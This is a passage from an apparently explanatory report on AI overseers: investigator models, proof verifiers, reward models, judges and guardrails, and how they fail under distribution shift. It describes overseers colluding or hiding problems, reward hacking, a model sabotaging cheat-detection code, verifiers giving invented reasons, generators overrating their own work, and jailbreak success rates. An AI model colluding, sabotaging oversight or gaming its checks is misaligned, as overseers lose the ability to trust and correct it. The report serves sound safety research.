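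log E_p[exp(λ · Judge)] ≥ E_q[log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ · Judge]

where E_p averages over the supervised system's own responses. The left side depends on what the supervised system really does, but is hard to estimate when the behaviour is rare. The right side can be estimated from proposed responses, and the inequality holds because the logarithm is a concave function.

Suppose the judge gives 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and the proposal model has learned to imitate exactly those responses in which the supervised system shows the behaviour. The bound is log ε + λ, where ε is the behaviour's true frequency. A prompt that raises the frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the bound by log 10, or about 2.3, even though a sample of 20 responses would probably contain no example in either case. At λ = 5, proposing the behaviour scores better than proposing ordinary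 responses only if the behaviour occurs more than about once in 150 responses.

A later version of Transluce's score adds a term for how natural the prompt is. In an invented example, an investigator looks for cases where a model spontaneously switches language mid-answer. Prompts that tell the model to switch get a judge score of only 0.09, because a requested switch isn't spontaneous, and the proposed responses have an average log probability of −13.8. Prompts that contain a foreign phrase or a hard-to-translate word get a higher judge score of 0.66, and the log probability rises to −5.2.

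Transluce used this method to find models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. It tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, because computing log p requires access to the supervised system's probabilities. A high bound is good evidence of a tendency if the judge is right, but a low bound could mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal model is poor at imitating it.

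The judge is still the easiest part to game. An investigator can raise its score by finding responses that a particular judge scores wrongly. In the invented example, a judge that is cheap to run therefore scores the practice attempts, and a more expensive one scores the final answer. This helps only if the two judges have different weaknesses.

Evolutionary search is a strong alternative to trained investigators. It repeatedly varies the most successful prompts and needs no training. Transluce has used it to produce behaviours that are otherwise hard to elicit, and the first goal for its planned broad oversight model is to come close to the performance of evolutionary search with the same amount of computation. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour.

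### Checking proofs

A proof verifier starts from a less certain ground truth, the opinion of human experts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a general model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier had to write a list of the problems it found, followed by its own score s′. If s is the expert's score, its reward was:

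R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required form and 0 if it doesn't.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0 to a proof deserving 0 receives full reward, even if the error it describes doesn't exist. A verifier trained this way could become good at predicting scores while giving false reasons for them, and those reasons would be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

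To stop the verifier from being rewarded for correct scores with invented reasons, Shao and colleagues had experts score its criticisms on whether the reported problems were real and justified the verdict. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce the experts' scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result, so an invented reason now reduces the reward to zero. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores became no less accurate. However, the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, so some of the gain could come from criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly and a mathematician would not.

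The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. When the researchers asked the generator to check its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

A generator that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

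As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. Expert marking was slow, so the researchers automated it. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If enough analyses agree on the lowest score and pass this check, the proof receives that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no problem, the proof receives a score of 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

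Repeated checking works well against careless mistakes by the verifier. If one reading misses an error half the time, eight independent readings will all miss it only once in 256 cases. But if the verifier has never learned to recognise a certain kind of error, all eight readings will miss it. The proof then receives a label of 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier that such proofs are sound. This is the most serious weakness of training a verifier on labels it produces itself, and occasional expert checks are the obvious protection.

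The strongest evidence that the verifier works is indirect. The final system, a single model that both wrote and checked proofs, improved its candidate proofs over up to 16 rounds and stopped when one passed 64 checks in a row. Experts then marked the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved completely had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

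Shao and colleagues report that their generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems. This result deserves less weight because their own verifier marked the answers, and only their generator had trained against that verifier. Kong and colleagues' later verifier outscored GPT-5.5 on expert-marked proofs, which is better evidence that a trained verifier can beat a strong general model at checking.

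### Tests close to the training data

These experiments show that training can make a model highly skilled at a fixed task, but the tests mostly used data that resembled the training data. Choi and colleagues tested their explainers on new neurons from the same Llama model, with excerpts from the same collections of text. Shao and colleagues measured the improvement in their verifier's criticisms on a held-out part of the dataset they used for training. The competition problems were new but similar in kind to the contest problems in the training set.

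Li and colleagues also tried their investigators on systems they hadn't been trained against. On a set of 50 harmful requests, an investigator trained against Llama-3.1 8B succeeded every time against that model and 98% of the time against a much larger Llama. Against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded at most 28% of the time. Some or all of this drop may be because those models were harder to provoke. The training data also mattered. The original data came from real conversations and may have included attacks written by people. When the researchers replaced it with synthetic conversations, success against Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100%, but success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to zero.

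Activation oracles have produced more encouraging results. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), their developers trained each oracle on a clean version of a model, then used it to examine versions that had been trained further. In a test where the altered model concealed a secret word, the oracle recovered 21% of the words, compared with 4% for the best alternative. The method assumes that a clean earlier version exists. Fornasiere and colleagues dispute this, because a model goes through several stages of training and an unwanted behaviour could enter at any of them.

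## Whether a narrow overseer is easier to trust

A developer who asks one general model to check another depends on the checker's honesty as well as its skill. If the checker has aims of its own, it might hide problems it finds, or collude with the system it is checking by letting bad behaviour pass. Some researchers argue that a narrow overseer is safer, because a system with few abilities and no goals has less reason to deceive anyone and fewer means of doing so. This is separate from Steinhardt's claim that specialists can become better at oversight than general models, because an overseer can be skilled or trustworthy without being both.

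Proponents of the safety argument use "narrow" to mean different things. Some mean a system that does a single task, while others mean one that has no goals or a model that is small. The meaning affects how much of the argument applies to the overseers that developers build today.

### Narrow services and the conditions for collusion

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. It describes AI systems as providing services, such as translation, and argues that these services could eventually cover every task, including developing new services, without any one system acting as an agent across all of them. The services would include criticising and monitoring other systems.

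*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay adapted from part of the report, describes one way to divide the work. Some models would propose plans, people would choose among the plans with advice from competing systems, and specialised agents would carry out small steps. Specialised overseers would monitor the work and report to people.

The essay assumes that any of these systems might try to deceive people, and describes when collusion would fail. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is much harder among many different systems with opposing objectives and little communication, especially if a single defector can expose the others. Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of staying silent about a deceptive plan, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them stay silent is 64% with two critics, but only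 about 11% with ten.

One objection is that dividing intelligence into services either produces components too weak to matter or leaves one component so capable that it poses the whole alignment problem. Drexler has replied that his argument about collusion depends on how people arrange the systems, not on limits to their intelligence. In his 2019 report, he also argues that developers can restrict a system to one task without restricting its knowledge of the world. On this account, a specialised overseer can know a great deal, and it is useful because it differs from the system it supervises.

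The most common arrangement is much less favourable. A single overseer repeatedly checks a single supervised system, and the two are also similar if a developer builds them from the same base model. Drexler himself cautioned that the services model reduces the problem of controlling general agents but doesn't solve it.

### A guardrail without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, put more weight on the absence of goals. They describe an agent as having affordances (the actions available to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. They think an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they associate with loss of control, so removing any one would avert most of those dangers. A narrow system has limited intelligence, while their proposed Scientist AI is highly intelligent but has no goals and can only compute probabilities in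 answer to questions.

One use for such a system is as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect:

1. The guardrail generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The estimate averages over competing explanations of the evidence. Suppose two explanations fit equally well, but the probability of harm is 20% under one and zero under the other. Ordinary training can settle on either explanation, so a conventional model might estimate the risk as zero. The average is 10%, which would block the action if the threshold were 1%.

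Several parts of the design are meant to keep goals from emerging. The system learns from fixed data and gets no feedback from the world. Each question goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions, and a question can specify that the answer will have no effect on events. The training objective has only one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system could not adjust its answers to influence people. The system also favours simple theories, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to encode a hidden agenda starts out 2¹⁰ (1,024) times less probable.

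These arguments are strongest for an ideal system. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the proposed inference methods only on small, domain-specific problems. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

Many existing overseers don't meet this standard. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only to predict labels accurately has no such preference, but one that artificially doubles the weight of one label does. A safety classifier trained to treat missed harm as worse than a false alarm would therefore be slightly goal-directed. An investigator is much more goal-directed, since its job is to find inputs that produce a chosen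 result. This doesn't make either dangerous, but their safety comes mainly from having few actions available.

The guardrail also has to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, or the agent might easily get around it. The proposal is therefore a poor argument for small specialists, since a guardrail for a leading general agent would need comparable abilities. It would be expensive, and its safety would depend almost entirely on its having no goals. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow AI systems could still collude.

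In 2026, an international group of more than 100 contributors, brought together by Singapore, included non-agentic guardrails in its priorities for AI safety research. Bengio was on the steering committee, so the group's support is not fully independent. The group presented the guardrail as a possibility to investigate, and noted that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that now oversee others. It considered this problem more serious because developers increasingly use AI to oversee their own internal research.

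### Shared errors without collusion

Two overseers can also fail together without either intending to. If each misses a share p of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each overseer misses 10% of harmful actions (p = 0.1), one overseer alone would miss 100 out of 1,000. Adding a second would reduce that to 10 if their misses were independent, but only to 55 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

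Under the same assumptions, an independent overseer that missed half of all harmful actions would reduce the number to 50. A much weaker overseer with different blind spots can therefore add slightly more than a strong one with similar blind spots. This is a good reason to want specialists even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone, provided that specialised training makes their errors different.

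Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the errors of general models are. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If c_obs is 91%, k is 0.5. For equally accurate models, k equals the correlation between their errors, so this matches the 5.5% case above.

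The measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues developed a version, CAPA, that counts them as disagreement and also uses the probability each model assigns to each possible answer. A CAPA score of zero means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" uses CAPA, a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Earlier studies had found that judges favour their own outputs, so rankings often leave out the judge's own model. Nine general-purpose models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity and true accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions.

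Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the smaller Qwen was 41% accurate and the Llama model 51%. The pattern extended beyond model families, with an average correlation across the judges of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received. After controlling for accuracy, which might have explained the pattern, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

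This can happen without favouritism in the human sense, because a judge without an answer key relies on what it has learned and so will tend to accept a mistake it would have made itself. The effect of similarity was generally greater for smaller judges, which counts against the idea that a small overseer will be more impartial. But none of the nine judges had been trained as a specialised overseer, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would reduce the effect.

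Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using Mamba, an alternative to the usual network architecture, may not avoid it. If this trend continues, buying an overseer from a rival company will give less protection than it appears to. These results are from February 2025 and cover none of today's leading models.

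Differences between models also seem to help when an overseer supplies training data. In 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students, the student generally improved more on tasks where its errors were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. The student was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers, so it had apparently learned something from the supervisor that it would not otherwise have known. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish that similarity causes either the differences in improvement or the bias in judging.

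These findings are in some tension with the success of the observer that shares Qwen3.6-27B's weights. Shared weights give an overseer better access to the supervised system, but probably also the same gaps in knowledge. If the model can't recognise a subtle bug in its own code, the observer may not recognise it either.

### What a specialist inherits

Most specialised overseers, including the neuron explainer and the Nemotron reward model, start as general models. Further training teaches such a model to oversee, but it may leave nearly all of the model's other abilities intact and doesn't necessarily correct its blind spots.

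In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models as guardrails, a compromise they admit would not be perfectly reliable. In the long term, they want to train Scientist AI from scratch, because a model first trained to imitate people might also acquire human-like agency.

Steinhardt has suggested a different reason for optimism: overseers can be much smaller than the most advanced models, so they are less likely to have strange emergent properties. This is a conjecture, and it may not apply to his own largest assistants, which are no longer small. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour far outside the training task, gives further reason for doubt.

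In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so small size alone does not prevent it. However, OpenAI researchers found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour.

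Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the training examples matters. If so, learning to label harmful requests as harmful is probably less risky than learning to produce them. This argument applies less clearly to investigators, because they learn to write prompts that provoke bad behaviour.

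Rewards may carry a similar risk. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. That model was not a specialised overseer, but developers train many overseers with rewards that come from imperfect checks. A verifier that learns to invent faults because a check rewards them is also learning to cheat, and it might start to misbehave in other ways.

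Misalignment in a narrow overseer might also be hard to notice. People discovered the misalignment in GPT-4o by asking it open-ended questions, which is impossible with an overseer that outputs only a score. Such an overseer can do less damage directly, but any bad tendency would appear only as a pattern in its scores, which a developer might mistake for ordinary error.

### Honest but wrong

An overseer with no goals can still approve a harmful action by mistake. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% probability of harm will allow one with a 5% probability if it estimates that probability at 0.2%. Honesty is still valuable, because a deceptive overseer could choose to fail when it mattered most. An honest overseer's errors are not deliberate, though they may still be concentrated in cases unlike those it learned from.

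Scientist AI is supposed to deal with unfamiliar cases by reporting its uncertainty, and Bengio and colleagues expect its estimates to become more accurate with more computing power. There is no comparable assurance for the overseers in current use. Restricting what they know could make the problem worse. A model that knows no chemistry can't help anyone make a chemical weapon, but it also can't tell which of two chemistry questions is dangerous.

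## Why competence fails outside the training domain

An honest overseer that scores well on tests can still misjudge most of the inputs it later receives, because the tests usually come from the same source as its training data. These later inputs can differ from the training data in at least five ways.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | The question distribution, Q | A grader trained on olympiad problems receives undergraduate ones |
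| Answers from new models | The response distribution, R | A newer model writes proofs with subtler errors |
| A new grading format | The kind of verdict required | A judge trained to pick the better of two answers has to mark a single answer out of 10 |
| A new hazard | The rule for a correct verdict, and often Q as well | A safety classifier with no category for prompt injection meets one |
| Inputs selected for high scores | R, in a direction that depends on the overseer's errors | A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one that scores highest |

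Singh and colleagues, who introduced the split between Q and R, tested judges on new answers to familiar questions and on new questions. The judges usually lost accuracy when either distribution changed. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used translation to change one distribution at a time. Their reward model compared summaries of English texts and chose the better one 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when they translated the texts into other European languages, and to 65.7% when they translated the summaries. One likely reason is that a misread text affects the scores of both summaries in much the same way, so the errors partly cancel. This was one small model on one task, but it suggests that an upgrade to the supervised system can reduce an overseer's accuracy more than a change in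 what users ask.

Selected inputs are hard to spot because each one may look ordinary. Suppose an overseer badly overrates one answer in 1,000. A random check of 100 answers will miss the problem about 90% of the time. But if a developer ranks 10,000 answers by the overseer's score, the top one will probably be among the ten or so it badly overrates.

### Surface features

Training rewards an overseer for reaching the right verdict, whatever the verdict is based on. If the better answers in the training data are usually longer, judging answers by length will work nearly as well as judging them by merit, and length is much easier to detect. *DynaCF* (2026) describes this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on correlations that hold in the training data but don't reflect the intended task. Common shortcuts for reward models include length, formatting and confident wording. *Preference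 Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out that a limited set of human preferences can fit several standards equally well, so more data of the same kind may not help.

Consider a judge that recognises the better of two answers on its merits in 20% of cases and picks the longer one in the rest. If the longer answer is also the better one in a share a of cases, then:

accuracy = 0.2 + 0.8a

In the training data a is 90%, so the judge is right 92% of the time. Suppose the supervised system then changes so that its long answers are mostly padding. If a falls to 25%, the judge's accuracy falls to 40%, which is worse than a coin toss, even though the judge has not changed.

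Another judge might recognise merit in 60% of cases and guess in the rest. It would score 80% on both sets of answers. A developer who compared the two judges only on familiar data would choose the first, which is far worse on the new answers.

Real judges can also do worse than chance. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer was superficially better, for example more fluent or more detailed. All four judges scored below 50% on every set.

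Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the source of reward models' reliance on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one cue, then rewrote the result to remove it, producing two versions that differed mainly in that cue. The researchers then compared reward models' choices with people's. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Across the five cues, the correlation between a cue and the verdict averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

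Following a surface feature isn't always a mistake. The reward models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but disagreed with people on only about 15% of them, because people usually preferred lists too.

The training data explain some of these preferences better than others. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which seems too small an imbalance to explain the whole effect. General models prompted to judge also have the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

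A test can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut if the test contains the same cue as the training data. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found an example in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. In its mathematics questions, every correct solution gave the final answer in a box, and every incorrect one under a heading. Swapping the two formats, without changing the mathematics, cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, which suggests that format had decided some of the verdicts.

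RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, has cues of its own. An automated search in *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting helped to separate preferred from rejected answers in some parts of it. In the safety part, one kind of apologetic refusal appeared in only one of the two groups. An overseer could therefore score well by using these cues, but these findings don't show that any particular overseer does.

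Testing a model on data from another source can reveal whether it relies on shortcuts, unless the new data contains the same ones. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined this in question-answering models. Results on many outside datasets were a good indication of which models relied on shortcuts. On others, the models' ranking was unrelated to that reliance, and those datasets were a worse guide than the original test data.

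A model can also lose surprisingly little accuracy when the subject changes completely. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts. A model that had learned to judge answers to Python programming tasks was 84% accurate at judging answers to questions about US history. It might have learned to recognise whether an answer follows the instruction.

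However, the models did much worse on tests designed to separate following instructions from giving a typical answer. In one test, the prompt included an instruction not to do something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, and a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred answers that disobeyed. Across all the shifts between training and test data, the largest model was right 66% of the time, but its verdicts agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever answer a language model assigns a higher probability. Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model had learned this rule from its training examples. Larger models did better on new subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose such mistakes.

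### From language model to classifier

Developers often fine-tune a language model as an overseer on thousands of examples that all have the same instruction and the same form of verdict. Because the instruction never varies, it doesn't help the model work out which verdict is right, and the model can ignore it without doing worse in training. When an operator later changes the instruction, the model may keep doing its old task.

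Huang and colleagues tested how much of a language model's general ability remains after this process. They trained three judges on the same data: Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote out its verdict; the same model with a classification layer in place of its text output; and DeBERTa, a model 20 times smaller. On one test the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and their verdicts matched one another's far more closely than they matched GPT-4's. Vicuna's ability to write and follow instructions had added almost nothing to its score. DeBERTa fell well behind on one other test, possibly because many of the inputs were too long for it to process in full.

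The researchers concluded that a fine-tuned judge is in effect a task-specific classifier. They also gave new instructions to judges that other teams had published. Two judges, when asked to focus on a particular quality such as factual accuracy or toxicity, mostly scored about the same as with their usual prompts. The one large exception was a judge called Auto-J, which scored 86.9% on a safety test with a prompt about safety and 71.8% without it, so it had not lost all its ability to follow instructions. Two other judges, when asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, kept to their old format and gave no explanation first.

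A new grading format can make an overseer look less capable than it is. Prometheus, a judge trained to score single answers, was right only 24.6% of the time on one test when asked to choose between two answers. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, accuracy rose to 54.2%. The format therefore caused much of the failure, but a judge trained for that test still did much better, at 82.4%.

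These judges date from 2023 and 2024 and were trained on instructions with little variety. Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model this much. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trained a reward model with help from a general language model and compared it with an ordinary preference classifier. On a test of surface biases, the classifier's performance collapsed, while the other model held up much better. On a test of following detailed instructions, that model even beat the general model that helped train it.

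### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if an overseer's confidence dropped with it. A reward model that compares two answers usually gets its confidence from their scores. If s₁ is the higher score and s₂ the lower:

confidence = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

If a reward model scores two answers 5 and 2, the formula that converts scores to confidence gives about 95% confidence that the first is better. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, not how similar the answers are to the training data. If the model gives extra points for length, a very long answer can get a very high score, so confidence can rise as answers become less like the training data.

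LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model on answers in which they had inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed a small share of the words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and matched accuracy even better than it had on the original answers. This suggests that slightly unfamiliar inputs can be the most misleading, and people are also less likely to notice them.

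Translation had a similar effect to random word changes, which the researchers acknowledge are not a realistic shift. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 14.5 percentage points on the original English data and 20.0 points when the answers were in another language. Translating only the source texts reduced the gap to 10.8 points, so unfamiliar input does not always make a model overconfident.

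A judge's confidence scores can help rank its verdicts even when they are badly calibrated. On a safety test outside its training domain, one judge studied by Huang and colleagues was right 82.5% of the time on a random half of the cases, and 95.1% of the time on the half where its output probabilities indicated most confidence. An operator could use this ranking to decide which verdicts to check first, without trusting the probabilities themselves.

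### A limit on the loss of accuracy

Learning theory gives an upper limit on how much accuracy an overseer can lose when its domain changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the correct label for each. New questions and new answers change the distribution, while a new hazard can change the rule. For an overseer h that gives yes-or-no verdicts, they prove that:

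ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the overseer's error rate in the target domain, T, where people use it.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain, S, which supplied the training data. An ordinary test estimates this.
- d(S, T) measures the shift between the domains. For any two rules the overseer could have learned, compare how often they disagree in S and in T. The largest difference for any pair of rules is ½d(S, T).
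- λ is the error of the best single rule the overseer could have learned, adding together its error rates in the two domains. It is large if no available rule works well in both.

The proof compares the overseer with that best rule. In the target domain, the overseer's error is at most the best rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher than in the source domain, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

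The judge that usually picks the longer answer shows how the terms work. Suppose it could have learned to follow either merit alone or length alone. The two rules disagree on 10% of the training pairs and 75% of the new ones, so ½d(S, T) is at least 65 percentage points. Following merit is always right, so λ is zero. The judge's source error is 8%, so the upper bound on its target error is at least 73%. Its actual target error of 60% is below that bound and therefore consistent with the theory, despite its low error in training.

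If all the terms on the right are small, the overseer's average error in the new domain must be small. A developer can estimate the source error from labelled training data and the shift from unlabelled inputs alone, but estimating λ requires labelled examples from the new domain. Suppose a new safety policy reverses the correct verdict on 30% of requests while the requests themselves stay the same. The measured shift is zero, but λ is at least 0.3, because every rule must be wrong about those requests under one policy or the other.

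The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean an overseer will fail. The reward model trained on Python and applied to US history stayed accurate despite a large change in its inputs.

For large neural networks, the bound rarely gives a useful number. When a developer estimates the shift from m unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound gains another term:

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

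Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible rules is, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If v and m are both one million, this term is about 22, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Language models have billions of parameters, so the theory is more useful for explaining how an overseer can fail than for certifying that it won't.

Even a small bound would limit only the average error on inputs drawn at random from the new domain, not the error on inputs that someone has sought out because the overseer gets them wrong.

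### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how far average and worst-case performance can differ. It learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

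The Go program KataGo lost to an opponent that even amateurs could beat. The opponent drew KataGo into unusual positions in which it allowed a large ring-shaped group of its own stones to be captured. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only partly, as the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move.

Go should be an unusually favourable setting for a robust system. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and an opponent can do nothing except place a stone or pass. The weakness was also known and easy to explain to a human beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, nevertheless found that three defences against it failed:

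- KataGo's developer added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. The updated program never lost to the original opponent, but after further training the opponent won 92% of games.
- The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. A newly trained opponent then won 81% of games against the final defender, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
- They built a program with a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

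The defences made some attacks harder, especially when the program searched further ahead. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped pattern. People handle these variations easily, but training the program on one did not reliably prepare it for the next.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that learning by self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may seldom meet positions that a very different opponent would create, so mistakes in those positions have little effect on its average strength. A program could play well in all but one position in a million and still lose every game to an opponent that knew how to reach it.

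The Go results show that a high average score doesn't limit how bad an overseer's worst errors can be. This matters most when the supervised system learns from the overseer's scores. The results don't show that specialised overseers have weaknesses as large as the Go program's, or that ordinary users would come across them, since the opponents could query the program as often as they liked and train on what they learned.

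## Measured losses in judges, reward models and step verifiers

An overseer can score worse on a new test because the test is outside its domain or because the test is harder. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the same test to a general model, to the overseer's base model before specialised training, or to a version of the overseer trained on the new kind of data. Many experiments omit this comparison. Where the published figures allow it, some reported losses come mostly from the test's difficulty, and others look more serious than they did without the comparison.

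### Fine-tuned judges against GPT-4

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's test sets and on several outside tests. They also ran GPT-4 on the same tests. Three of the judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J, were trained to choose the better of two answers, and the table shows their accuracy. LLMBar, one of the outside tests, has one set of ordinary answer pairs and four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer looks better on the surface.

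| Test | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test set | 82.4% | 66.4% | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's own test set | 68.2% | 69.0% | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| Multi-turn dialogues | 48.7% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 66.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 93.5% |
| LLMBar, one adversarial set | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 64.2% |

JudgeLM scored 2 points below GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test set and 18 points below it on multi-turn dialogues. All the judges had trained only on single exchanges. The dialogues were harder for GPT-4 too. It scored 17 points lower on them than on JudgeLM's test set, while JudgeLM scored 34 points lower. Difficulty may therefore explain about half of JudgeLM's loss. It can't explain why JudgeLM scored 31 points below GPT-4 on the ordinary LLMBar pairs, which have no deliberate traps in the answers and on which GPT-4 had its best score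 in the table.

The high scores on familiar tests are also somewhat suspect. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts in both JudgeLM's training data and its test set, so 82.4% is how often JudgeLM reproduced GPT-4's verdicts, including any mistakes. On the fourth judge's own test set, Prometheus's marks had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference marks, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But the reference marks also came from GPT-4, so Prometheus had learned to predict marks given under one particular scheme, which doesn't make it a better judge of quality. Its correlation was 0.87 on a second part of the test, labelled as out-of-distribution, but that part may not have differed much from the training data, because GPT-4 marked both.

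Changing the format reduced the judges' performance far more. Prometheus, which was trained to give marks, scored between 16% and 29% on three tests that required choosing between two answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained only to choose, gave marks on the Prometheus test that had correlations of about 0.4 with the reference marks. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, reached 0.61.

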